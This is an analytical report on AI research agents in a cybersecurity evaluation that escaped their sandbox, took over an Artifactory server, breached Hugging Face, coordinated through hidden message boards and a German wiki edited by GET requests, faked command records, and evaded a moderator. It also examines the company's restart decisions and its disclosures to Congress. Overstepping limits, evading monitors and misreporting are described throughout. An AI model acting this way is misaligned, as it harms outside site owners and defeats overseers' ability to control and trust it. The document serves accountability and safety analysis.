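### The repair and the restart

Before turning the tests back on, OpenAI made several changes over July 5 and 6. It removed the credential that research agents had been sharing, blocked the route they had used to become administrators and limited the kinds of requests they could send to Artifactory. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI believed by early July that it had fixed the problem.

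If OpenAI sincerely believed the fix would work, that counts against recklessness, even though the fix failed. OpenAI can also point out that the agents got out again through a different flaw, which nobody could have been expected to patch because neither OpenAI nor Artifactory's maker knew about it.

But OpenAI could have expected another vulnerability. The evaluation measured how well models exploit vulnerabilities in software, and the agents had just exploited a previously unknown one in the server that OpenAI was about to give back to them. Repairing the server made sense if the server was the problem, but it was a poor response to agents that were good at finding vulnerabilities and had a strong incentive to look for them.

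The repair also did not change the model. OpenAI notes in the technical report that the research agents that started the second message board had been in training while the first one was available. Clearing the server deleted their messages but not what they had learned about leaving messages, and they had a new board within about 16 hours of getting back online. The people approving the restart could have anticipated this only if they had known about the first board, and OpenAI says the leaders handling the incident did not.

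OpenAI seems to have been more careful in another case. On July 20, the day before it disclosed its role in the breach, it reported that it had paused internal use of a long-horizon model (one built to work on a task for a long time) after the model got around its sandbox. It restored access weeks later, after adding new monitoring and testing it by replaying cases in which the model had misbehaved. The pause probably began before July 7. If so, somebody at OpenAI already treated a sandbox escape as a reason to stop until better monitoring had been added and tested. In the ExploitGym case, the company changed the server and was testing again two days later.

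### What OpenAI could have done instead

The easiest precaution would have been to have software read the agents' chains of thought during the tests. OpenAI already did this for many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not for these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have paged security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little optimistic, because OpenAI has improved its monitors by studying this incident.

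The monitoring worked on June 27, but the responders let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The June 27 responders had confirmed that their alert was real, so if it had counted as one of the most severe, following this rule would have stopped the run two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face's servers.

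OpenAI could also have cut the test environment off from the internet more thoroughly. On July 20 it first blocked all outbound network access from these research systems, and it later removed Artifactory from them entirely. OpenAI made these changes in a crisis, and other research suffered, but the changes show that the tests did not have to depend on a server with an internet connection.

It would be unfair to treat these later changes as an admission that the earlier arrangements were careless. Federal courts don't let plaintiffs use later fixes to prove negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make them. Courts can admit evidence of such fixes to show that a precaution was feasible, if the company disputes that, and feasibility is the issue here.

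The best defense of OpenAI is that tests like these exist to reveal dangerous behavior. A company that never let its models try to hack anything would release them without knowing what they could do. Under the Model Penal Code, conduct is reckless only if the risk is unjustifiable as well as substantial, and a court would consider the purpose of the conduct. The purpose of these tests seems a good justification for running ExploitGym and switching off the classifiers.

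The need to find out how dangerous the models were is a much weaker justification for the July 7 restart. A laboratory may have excellent reasons to grow a dangerous virus, but they don't justify growing it in a cabinet that has just leaked. OpenAI also didn't have to leave the agents unwatched to measure their abilities. A classifier that blocks hacking would distort the result, but a monitor that alerts a human doesn't affect the score unless someone intervenes. And OpenAI already had an important part of the answer by July 5, when it knew that the models could take over one of its own servers.

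Other precautions are more debatable. OpenAI could have run the agents with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. In a later experiment, this made agents more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure. But agents told to stay in bounds might also try less hard at the permitted hacking, and OpenAI wanted to see their best effort. It could also have dropped the 198 unsolved tasks, which accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board, but success on those tasks would have taught it the most.

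The consequences of waiting are unknown. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so it may have faced a deadline, but no public evidence connects the restart to one. If the test was a routine measurement, delaying it a week to check that the agents could not get out again would have done little harm. If OpenAI needed the results to decide on safeguards for a model it was about to release, it would have a better case for hurrying, though it could still have turned on the monitoring.

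### The records that would settle it

When the senators' letters came out, OpenAI's spokesperson referred back to the August report in a statement that ABC News carried, and did not address the word "reckless." The two most important facts are still unknown: whom the team told in May and who approved the restart in July.

Someone presumably recorded the May sighting in a chat message, ticket or email, and that record would show how much anyone understood. If the message told a senior research manager that agents were getting onto the internet, and the reply was to continue training anyway, Hawley would have good grounds for the word "reckless". If it sat unread in a channel about software bugs, the failure was organizational, and "negligent" would be more accurate.

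The most useful record for June 27 is the on-call log, which gives the responders' reasons. They may have judged that the activity was confined to OpenAI's own network. That would have been a mistake, but it would not show indifference to outsiders. The July 5 incident file should show whether anyone objected to resuming and whether anyone looked up the earlier alert, which was only eight days old and involved the same server and evaluation. A written objection that a manager overruled would be very strong evidence of recklessness.

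Casar had asked OpenAI about reported cases in which monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests. In his September letter, he complained that no OpenAI document had described, confirmed or denied them. Deliberately switching off monitoring after agents had started misbehaving would be very hard to defend, but an accidental disconnection would add little to what is already known.

The outside investigators cannot fill these gaps. METR says its investigation covered June 26 to July 13, so its team did not examine the May sighting. TechSpot reports that the company's response was also out of scope, so no one independent has reported why staff let the June run continue or why they resumed in July. According to The Decoder, METR has since argued that a thorough investigation needs complete transcripts and interviews with staff. The interviews matter more here because the agents'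 transcripts cannot show what a manager knew.

It's also possible that nobody really approved the restart. In its technical report, OpenAI promises to clarify "decision rights" for misalignment incidents, including who can pause activity and who approves restarting it. OpenAI would not need to clarify this if it had been clear in July. The evaluations may have resumed simply because Artifactory was working again and no one had told the researchers to wait. In that case, no one would have made the reckless decision Hawley is looking for, and the fault would be that OpenAI let such a dangerous test resume by default.

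## Did OpenAI withhold important details?

Hawley's other charge was that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" and had given the METR and Redwood investigators too little to work with. There is good evidence that OpenAI limited the investigators to a narrow set of events, but little evidence that it cut important text from a report. The most serious omission turned out to be a separate incident that nobody had asked the investigators to examine.

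### What OpenAI cut

The only redactions on record are in METR's report. OpenAI wrote its own report, so it could omit details without redacting them. Forlini noticed that it contained no code and none of the agents' messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at the Black Hat security conference in early August. Hugging Face's account was a few pages shorter but included lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI also called one affected company "Organization 1" instead of naming it.

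The most useful missing detail is the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents. METR reports that OpenAI instructed the agents to use only the specified weakness and warned them that they would fail if they used another approach. But neither METR nor OpenAI published the wording, so readers can't judge how clearly OpenAI told the agents what was off limits.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The two sides negotiated wording to mark the cuts. METR states on the first page that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The cuts it notes include:

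- some context about how OpenAI trained and used IM1, the research model behind most of the attack
- most of the raw chain of thought (METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 excerpts, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased others)
- a figure related to the length of the transcripts
- part of the name that the attack's most prominent organizer gave itself.

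OpenAI's reason for all four was intellectual property.

METR's statement makes it hard to argue that OpenAI removed the substance of the report. But METR's conclusions were about what the agents did and why, while Hawley wants to know whether OpenAI should have foreseen the breach. The missing context about IM1's training could matter a lot to that question. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the model to persist and collaborate.

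METR also had reasons to be gentle with OpenAI. It acknowledges in a footnote that it relies on good relationships with AI companies and that it knew its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. It says these concerns affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. It also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. METR's factual findings are therefore more trustworthy than its choice of emphasis.

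### What the investigators could not examine

Blumenthal (2026) cites a September 3 New York Times report that said OpenAI dictated the terms and allowed data on only one week. That is nearly right. The official period ran 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, but METR confirms that virtually all the data it reviewed dated from July 7 or later. METR did get, on request, the transcript of the agent believed to have first taken over Artifactory on June 26. Its copy of the message board ran to July 19, but it left the last six days out of its graphs because they were out of scope.

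The investigators had extensive transcripts from the week of the attack. OpenAI first gave them about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection could easily miss agents that only posted on the board. When METR raised the problem, OpenAI supplied a much larger set covering nearly all the relevant activity. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR saw no sign that it had.

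The investigators could not query IM1. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use the model either, which is consistent with its account that it stopped all work with IM1 on July 25, four days before the investigators arrived. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset. The transcripts didn't show when each action took place, and OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct this. METR estimated the times itself.

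The agents caused some of the gaps. About 7 percent of the transcripts contain faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes METR found were small tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

So Hawley would be wrong to suggest that the investigators had too little information to explain the attack itself, but he was right about what came before and after it. METR says the training incidents in May and June, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were out of scope. It also could not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

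METR had previously published a list of questions that such an investigation should answer. The seven questions it agreed on with OpenAI left out three of these: whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behavior. OpenAI added a question about whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the behavior. The question was reasonable, and the impossible tasks clearly did contribute, but it directed attention to the test and away from the company running it.

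The break-in to OpenAI's systems was a serious omission. According to OpenAI, on July 19 agents used a known Linux flaw to take control of a machine that Artifactory ran on. In a separate run that day, agents using another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to become Artifactory administrators again. The escalation gave agents full control of a cluster of OpenAI's cloud servers, where they opened connections that may have exposed part of its internal systems to the internet. OpenAI says the model in the separate run belonged to the same family as Astra, its next product, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behavior. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, eight days after METR's report came out.

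OpenAI disclosed both this break-in and the earlier training incidents in its August report. But the public has only OpenAI's account of them. METR did not see the report before publication, and checking it was outside METR's scope.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes several critics of this arrangement. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which someone has destroyed the wreckage and the investigators get a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. He was right about the time pressure, since METR had to rely on AI agents for most of its reading. The comparison to destroyed wreckage is weaker, because OpenAI preserved and handed over most of the records for the week in question. David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, made the better point that METR's access depended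 entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. METR could ask for more data, as it did, but could not require OpenAI to provide it.

### The German wiki

On September 4, nine days after the two reports, a research group called the Nightingale collective revealed that AI agents had taken over DseWiki, a German-language programming site. The wiki was 25 years old and had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Published counts of the agents' posts range from more than 15,000 to Blumenthal's "nearly 20,000". Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 posts under 3,700 different names.

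These agents were different from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. The researchers believe OpenAI had given them timed research questions and allowed them to read the web but not post to it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, explains how they probably got around the ban on posting. A browser normally fetches a page with a GET request, which is not supposed to change anything on the site, so OpenAI's filter let GET requests through. Some very old wiki software accepts edits in a GET request, and the agents used this to leave one another answers and tips for evading restrictions. When a moderator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, the agents made backup copies with names starting with ZZZ.

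The researchers had gone looking for stray agents after the Hugging Face breach. They asked another AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of software someone could write to with a GET request, and its suggestions included old wikis. They then had to work out whose agents they had found.

Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". This is weak evidence by itself, because anyone can pick a username. The server logs are stronger evidence, because about 98.5 percent of the agents' edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI often uses, though many other companies use it too. To fake this, a prankster would have needed to rent Azure machines and post thousands of messages about research tasks to a site that almost nobody read, so OpenAI was already the most likely source.

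The next day, OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement in the "wiki incident", saying that "our agents wrote to several internet sites". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints the full statement.

### When OpenAI knew, and who had asked

The researchers suspect that OpenAI found out about the wiki in June. Its agents made about 13,000 edits in the week after June 16, then stopped completely on June 22. Nolan reports that they stopped abruptly after people or entities tied to known OpenAI web addresses visited the wiki. The agents' runs might have ended on their own, but the visits make it more likely that somebody at OpenAI saw the posts and stopped the agents. Another burst of edits followed on July 1 and 2, so if OpenAI did step in, it may not have fixed the problem.

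Sources inside OpenAI gave Reuters a later date. In a passage Willison quotes, two people familiar with the matter said on September 4 that officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Both accounts could be true if a research team stopped the agents in June without telling senior staff, as seems to have happened with the Artifactory message board. Four people also told Reuters that some colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one.

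The June date also matters to Hawley's charge of recklessness. If OpenAI's staff shut down the wiki agents on June 22, the company restarted its cybersecurity evaluations 15 days after its staff had seen a large group of agents get around their restrictions and work together.

OpenAI explained its silence by saying it had treated misalignment, meaning AI behavior that departs from what people intend, mostly as a research topic. It had already published examples of agents using the internet in unintended ways and considered the wiki another such example. It added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting these incidents.

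This has some merit. The wiki agents had permission to be online, and what they did was closer to spam than to hacking. But a volunteer spent hours cleaning up after them, which no one has to do for an example in a research paper. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. OpenAI's August report also included a section on how agents had communicated in May, before the breach. If it had mentioned the thousands of messages agents left on a public site that same spring, readers would have learned that the problem went beyond one badly secured server.

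METR's team had no chance to investigate the wiki because its scope excluded whether the breach was part of a wider pattern. But in the August 10 letter published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, House members had asked how often in the past year an internally deployed model or agent had acted outside its authorized boundary, and whether each case happened in training, evaluation or ordinary use. The wiki seems to fit that question well, and much better than their question about agents breaching other companies or copying their proprietary information.

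Casar complained that OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote to its August 31 reply but did not describe or count them. If the Reuters sources are right, OpenAI officials knew about the wiki by the time of the reply. This omission, which is unrelated to redaction, is the best evidence that OpenAI withheld something important.

OpenAI also reported the wiki incident to the European Commission, which confirmed this on September 7 but would not say when it received the report. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, while no US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki. The European requirement may have been unclear, though. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the incident does not fit cleanly into either reporting category in the EU code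 of practice. Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. That would be hard to deny if the Commission received the report before August 31.

### More than ten other sites

On September 9, the date of Hawley's letter, Reuters reported that the agents had used more than ten other websites. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman reviewed findings from six investigators or groups, one of which counted 18 new sites and another 23. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher had set up, the personal pages of two Polish tech workers, and link-shortening services at Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto.

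The investigators mostly connected these sites to the German wiki by matching text. They looked for identical strings of data posted around the same time, the same or similar usernames, and work on the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Some also traced posts to Azure addresses. An identical long string on two sites is good evidence that the same agents visited both, or at least that agents on the two sites were sharing material. A similar username is much weaker evidence, especially once the wiki posts were public and anyone could copy them.

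Reuters could not verify every site. Axios' more cautious *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company and that many held only a few posts. OpenAI itself referred to "several internet sites", so at least some of the finds are probably genuine.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that the agents also collected access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to pull data from an FBI crime statistics site. The statistics were public, and the researchers stressed that the agents had not hacked a private FBI database. But the attack on Hugging Face also began with the use of other people's keys.

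OpenAI did not say how many sites its agents had used. It told Reuters that a broader, ongoing review had found nothing else that matched the Hugging Face breach in severity or scale.

OpenAI's claim about severity is believable, since nobody has shown that the wiki agents broke into a company's production systems. Scale is more debatable. The Hugging Face agents posted far more messages, but in under a week, while the wiki activity lasted more than a month and involved three times as many names as there were agents on the Artifactory board. One agent could use several names, so the two counts are hard to compare. The Hugging Face breach was also so serious that many lesser incidents could still be ones Congress would want to know about.

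The review was also far from finished. A week later, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In October it disclosed another four, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of these "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. OpenAI's statement to Reuters may have been honest, but it could only cover what the company had found by September 9.

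### Good reasons to redact, and what Hawley could do about them

Some of what OpenAI left out probably should stay out of public reports. Other companies run Artifactory, and publishing working attack code before they had installed a fix would have put them at risk. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog and helped test the patches. This reason for secrecy gets weaker as more users install the patches.

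Staff names are also fair to withhold from the public. The engineer who advised on June 27 that the test could continue may have been fairly junior, and the public can learn what went wrong without knowing who it was. But Hawley's staff would need the name to ask the engineer the reason for that advice.

OpenAI's claims about trade secrets are harder to assess from outside. Its training methods are valuable, and competitors can use a model's raw chain of thought to train their own models. But a company can also withhold embarrassing information by calling it intellectual property, and readers who see only that something was left out can't tell which reason applies. OpenAI might also claim legal privilege over some records, since it brought in CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers. Congressional committees generally maintain that they don't have to accept attorney-client privilege, though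 they often do.

None of these reasons explains the silence about the wiki, where the agents' posts were already public.

Hawley could have looked at sensitive material without publishing it. In his 2025 inquiry into AI chatbots, he invited companies to discuss a confidentiality agreement with his staff if they considered any material proprietary (*Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*). His staff could also have read documents at OpenAI's offices without taking copies, or accepted versions with the names removed and asked for particular names later. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover documents held by Congress, so a competitor could not use it to get them.

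OpenAI would still be taking a risk, because a confidentiality agreement with a senator depends largely on trust. The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits and prosecution over what they say in official proceedings. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put them in the public record. The Supreme Court ruled the next year that he could not be questioned or prosecuted for doing so.

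The best document for Hawley to request on these terms would be the private report that METR gave OpenAI. His staff could compare it with the published version to see what OpenAI had cut, and judge for themselves whether those details were important.

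## The sixteen questions and the documents demanded

Hawley gave Altman 22 days to answer 16 questions and hand over documents. The full list is in the letter, which CyberScoop posted with Kapko's article. The news stories describe the questions by subject and barely quote them. The comparison below relies on those descriptions, not on the letter's numbered text.

Axios reports that the questions were about the breach and OpenAI's response. Hawley also wanted a wide array of documents about the breach and OpenAI's general internal policies and procedures. The Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle calls the questions "detailed" and says he also asked for records of how the company handled rogue AI activity. Kapko writes that Hawley sought detailed internal communications, exhaustive technical information and the reasoning behind OpenAI leaders' decisions and actions around the time of the hack.

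Kapko also quotes one question, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" It may have been a closing remark in the body of the letter rather than one of the 16.

Three weeks was a realistic deadline for written answers. House Democrats had sent OpenAI 23 questions (by The Next Web's count) on August 10, and the company replied on August 31. Documents usually take longer because a company's lawyers want to read each one before releasing it.

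### What the public already knew

The table groups Hawley's reported requests by subject and compares them with what OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and the press had published by September 9.

| Subject | What Hawley reportedly sought | What was already public | Answered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff knew, and when | Internal communications, according to Kapko | The dates of the main alerts and roughly what responders found, but not their messages or whom the team told in May | In part |
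| Who decided to continue | The reasoning of OpenAI's leaders, according to Kapko | On-call staff advised that the June run need not stop. OpenAI has not said who approved the July restart | Mostly open |
| How OpenAI contained and monitored the agents | Exhaustive technical information, according to Kapko | The layout of the test environment, the flaws the agents used and the lack of chain-of-thought monitoring, but not the agents' exact instructions | Mostly |
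| What outside investigators saw | Hawley complained of their "limited visibility", but press accounts describe no particular question | METR's description of its data, its scope and the main cuts, but not its private report to OpenAI | Mostly |
| Other incidents | Records of how OpenAI handled rogue AI activity, according to Deccan Chronicle | The May and June training incidents, the July 19 break-in at OpenAI and the German wiki, but no complete list | In part |
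| Changes since the breach | The steps OpenAI took in response, according to Axios | OpenAI's own list of changes, which no outsider has checked | In part |
| Liability | "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" | Neither company's main account of the breach gives its cost or says who will pay | Open |

The request for internal communications was probably the most useful one in Hawley's letter, because outsiders knew far more about the agents than about the people running them. METR's team had more than a thousand transcripts of what the agents did and thought, but nobody outside OpenAI had published comparable records of its staff, such as the chat messages of the team that noticed the message board in May. The request for technical information was less urgent, except where it covered a few remaining gaps, such as the agents' instructions and the training of IM1.

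The Next Web similarly argued that OpenAI had already published what happened, so the useful questions were why the evaluations restarted, who authorized the restart, and whether and how OpenAI escalated the May sighting. Hawley did not word his questions this way, but OpenAI could hardly explain its leaders' reasoning without covering the restart.

OpenAI's July statement gave Hawley a basis for asking about other incidents. The company wrote that its models had also used code-pasting sites, screenshot services and other public web tools, and had read data in two outside accounts that they did not use against Hugging Face. It said it would continue to notify the owners of affected services, so it presumably kept a record of whom it had told and when.

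That list would be more useful than a general description of how OpenAI handles rogue agents, because Hawley's staff could compare it with the sites that researchers had found on their own. If the German wiki was missing, or appeared only after September 4, they would know that OpenAI had been notifying some owners and not others, and could ask how it chose.

Most of the changes since the breach are promises, though they look well documented. The Next Web reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its most advanced models until it had done more security work. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the company had already slowed its frontier development while it strengthened its safeguards.

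A pause like this ends when somebody decides that the fix is good enough, and that kind of decision went wrong in July. Hawley could ask who would make the decision this time, what evidence they would need and whether anyone outside the company would see that evidence first. Most of his inquiry concerned past events, but answers to these questions could still have prevented future problems.

### What makes a question hard to evade

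In the 1960s, a lawyer at a bankruptcy hearing asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had held one for about six months. That was true, but he had also held a personal Swiss account for years. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because the answer was literally true. The Court thought it was the lawyer's job to notice the evasion and ask again.

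Several appeals courts have applied the same reasoning to section 1001, the false-statements law that covers replies to Hawley. So if Hawley asked a loosely worded question, OpenAI could reply with true statements about something slightly different and run little risk under that law. A deliberate attempt to mislead him might still count as obstruction.

OpenAI's reply to the House Democrats, who had asked for the incident logs, is a milder example. According to Casar, the company pointed them to its Black Hat talk, its blog post, the METR study and technical reports, but did not release the logs. He called the response "insufficient".

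Pointing to published documents can be a legitimate way to answer, and the August report does answer many questions. Federal court rules let a party in a lawsuit answer some written questions by pointing to its business records, provided it identifies them in enough detail for the other side to find the answer. Those rules don't apply to Congress, but Hawley could have made a similar request by asking OpenAI to cite the relevant page and to say where its reports did not contain the answer.

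A question about a particular decision is the most likely to get a straight answer. If Hawley asked why OpenAI resumed cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, the company would have to explain that decision or visibly avoid the question. It could answer a broader question, such as how it decides whether a test is safe to run, by describing its principles at length.

Dates matter in these questions because OpenAI has changed its practices. If Hawley asked, "What are your procedures for pausing a dangerous test?", OpenAI could accurately describe its new 30-minute rule for severe alerts, and a hurried reader might not notice that the answer didn't cover June. Asking for the procedure in force on June 27 avoids this problem.

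Investigators should also ask for names, or at least job titles. OpenAI's August report identifies the staff involved only by team, which is reasonable in a public document, but readers can't tell whether a warning reached anyone with the authority to stop the tests.

Documents from the time are better evidence than answers lawyers write in September, because the people who wrote them in June didn't know a breach was coming. It helps to ask for a document that must exist if the company's account is true. The responders who advised on June 27 that the run could continue must have told somebody, probably in writing, since they were an on-call team.

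Hawley also has to allow for the possibility that nobody decided to restart the tests. If he demanded only the name of the executive who approved the restart, and the tests had resumed once the server was working, OpenAI could truthfully reply that no executive approved it without explaining what happened. Adding "if nobody approved it, explain how testing resumed" would get him that explanation.

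Long questions can also be easier to evade, because a company can answer the easy parts at length and skip the rest. Federal court rules limit each party to 25 written questions, counting separate subparts, unless the judge or the other side agrees to more. Congress has no such limit, and since Reuters calls Hawley's 16 questions detailed, some of them may well have had several parts.

### Which of Hawley's requests pass

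The request for internal communications is the strongest because any relevant messages have already been written, and OpenAI can't alter them now without committing a crime. It would have been stronger if Hawley had limited it to a few dates and people. A demand for all messages about the breach would mostly turn up the thousands that staff must have written after July 20, when everybody at OpenAI was talking about it.

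The request for leaders' reasoning concerns the right people but is easier to evade. Two months after a decision, anyone can give a sensible reason for it, and may even believe it. Hawley would do better to ask what the leaders had read before they decided, because his staff could check the answer.

OpenAI would have found it difficult to evade the technical questions or answer them falsely, because METR's team had already seen most of the relevant transcripts and Hugging Face had its own logs. For the same reason, Hawley would learn less from the answers.

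Policies and procedures are the weakest part of the document request. OpenAI could send hundreds of pages of policies on how it trains, tests and releases models, and Hawley would still not know whether anyone followed them in the first week of July. They would help him only if he could compare them with a record of what people did. If the written procedure in June required staff to stop a test when agents left their sandboxes, and the responders let it run, the case for at least negligence would be much stronger. If OpenAI had no such procedure, that would point to a failure by management rather than by whoever was on call that night.

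OpenAI could answer questions about its response to the breach by repeating the long list of improvements in its August 26 post. To learn anything new, Hawley would have to ask which changes were already working on September 9, when each one began and how OpenAI had tested it.

### Two questions worked through

The following example of a strong question and the answers to it are illustrations, and none of the wording is Hawley's or OpenAI's.

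"Who approved the resumption of cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, 2026, and had that person seen the June 27 alert? Provide the message or ticket that records the approval. If nobody approved it, explain how the evaluations resumed."

In a full answer, OpenAI might say that a research manager approved the restart on the morning of July 7 after reading a summary of the July 5 incident that did not mention the June alert, and attach a copy of the message. This would be fairly good for OpenAI because it would suggest that the manager didn't know enough to be reckless, though Hawley would want to know why the summary left out an alert from eight days before. If the message showed that the manager had read about both incidents and restarted the tests because a release was due, Hawley would have most of what he needed for his main charge.

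An evasive answer might read, "OpenAI resumed evaluations after rebuilding the affected service with additional protections. As our August 26 report explains, the broader implications of the earlier activity were not yet understood." Both sentences could be true, but anyone comparing the reply with the question could see that it contains no name and no message. Hawley could publish the question and reply together and ask again.

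Hawley's own "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" is an example of a weak question. OpenAI might reply, again hypothetically, that liability depends on the facts of each case and the applicable law, that it takes its responsibilities seriously, and that it has worked closely with Hugging Face since July. This reply would be hard to fault because Hawley asked about AI in general, and liability does vary from case to case.

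A full answer would require OpenAI to volunteer information Hawley hadn't asked for, such as whether it accepts responsibility for Hugging Face's costs or whether its insurance covers damage done by its agents. He could have asked instead: "Has OpenAI paid Hugging Face, or agreed to pay it, for the costs of the breach? If so, how much, and did Hugging Face give up any right to sue?" OpenAI might refuse to say, perhaps because of a confidentiality clause, but a general discussion of tort law would not answer those questions.

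Hugging Face might also be able to help, because somebody has probably already estimated what the breach cost. Reuters reports that Nvidia is buying the company for nearly $13 billion, and buyers usually ask about legal claims and recent security failures before a deal of that size.

The liability question is useful, though it won't produce evidence about OpenAI. Altman can't settle who should pay when an AI agent damages someone else's property, but Congress can, and a senator may ask such a question mainly to get his colleagues to think about it.

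### What the two charges would need

The press accounts don't mention the questions below, although some of the 16 may cover them. An answer to each of these questions would help to determine whether OpenAI was reckless or withheld something important.

The biggest gap is probably whether OpenAI had rated IM1's hacking ability before it ran the tests without classifiers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its published policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards they require. The April 2025 version covers even AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance what its models can do. IM1 may well have qualified. In that case OpenAI should have a dated report on the model's capabilities, and Hawley could see whether anyone had predicted that it could break out. If OpenAI decided that the policy did not apply to a research model, he could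 ask who decided that and why.

The same policy gives a role to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff who advise OpenAI's leaders on these risks, and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI wrote in July that it would take the breach to both bodies after completing its review. It published the results on August 26, so by September 9 the two bodies had either discussed the breach or were due to. The papers they received may contain a franker account of who made which mistake than a blog post would. Blumenthal asked about the safety committee in his letter, so OpenAI would have had to address the subject anyway.

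California may hold another relevant record. SB 53, a state law that took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Any summary OpenAI sent in the spring would show what it was telling the state about its internal agents while they were starting their first message board. It might contain very little about them, since the law covers catastrophic risks and OpenAI may not have thought its test agents posed one.

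To judge whether the risk was justified, Hawley would need to know what harm a delay in July would have caused. He could ask for the launch schedule of GPT-5.6 Sol as it stood on July 5 and for any messages that mentioned the schedule in connection with the tests.

The most useful question for judging the charge of withholding is when OpenAI's staff and its leaders each first learned that agents were posting on the German wiki, and who decided to leave this out of the August 31 reply to Congress. If the leaders learned of it after August 31, the reply was incomplete but honest, but the omission would be much harder to excuse if they had known for weeks.

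Hawley could also have asked whether OpenAI would let METR or someone else examine the May sighting and the decision to restart, with interviews and full access to the messages. This would avoid relying on written answers, whose contents OpenAI chooses.

### What OpenAI could fairly resist

OpenAI would be right to object to a request for its policies and procedures "more broadly", as Axios puts it. Most of the company's policies, such as those on hiring and advertising, have no bearing on whether its agents could escape. A fair request would cover its rules on containment, monitoring and incident response between May 12, when an agent left the first note, and July 20, when OpenAI realized what had happened.

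State attorneys general went further in their August letter, which listed "all materials relating in any way" to the intrusion. Such broad wording suits a demand to preserve evidence, because nobody outside the company knows yet which records will matter, but it works badly as a list of documents to hand over by October 1.

Hawley's staff could have too much material to read. METR had about 1,300 transcripts. If only 500 of them ran to a million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 25,000 hours to read those 500, which is more than twelve years of full-time work. METR's team used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, but a Senate subcommittee might not want to rely on an OpenAI model to investigate OpenAI.

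Hawley would do better to ask for a small selection of transcripts, such as those of the eleven agents that coordinated most of the attack, the agent that took over Artifactory on June 26, and the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials on July 10. People could read the important parts of those themselves.

The transcripts and the message board also contain credentials and private files that the agents took from Hugging Face and its users. Sending complete copies to the Senate would spread that data further, so OpenAI could reasonably remove it first if it marked and explained each cut. A confidentiality agreement like the one Hawley offered in his chatbot inquiry would protect most trade secrets.

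Anything OpenAI told Hawley could also end up in other investigations. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24, and according to The Next Web, 42 attorneys general had opened a broader inquiry. OpenAI's lawyers would want its answers to match across all of these investigations, and would probably prefer to keep them short.

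If OpenAI had already collected its records on the breach for the Alabama subpoena, though, it would have a hard time claiming to Hawley that finding them would take too long.

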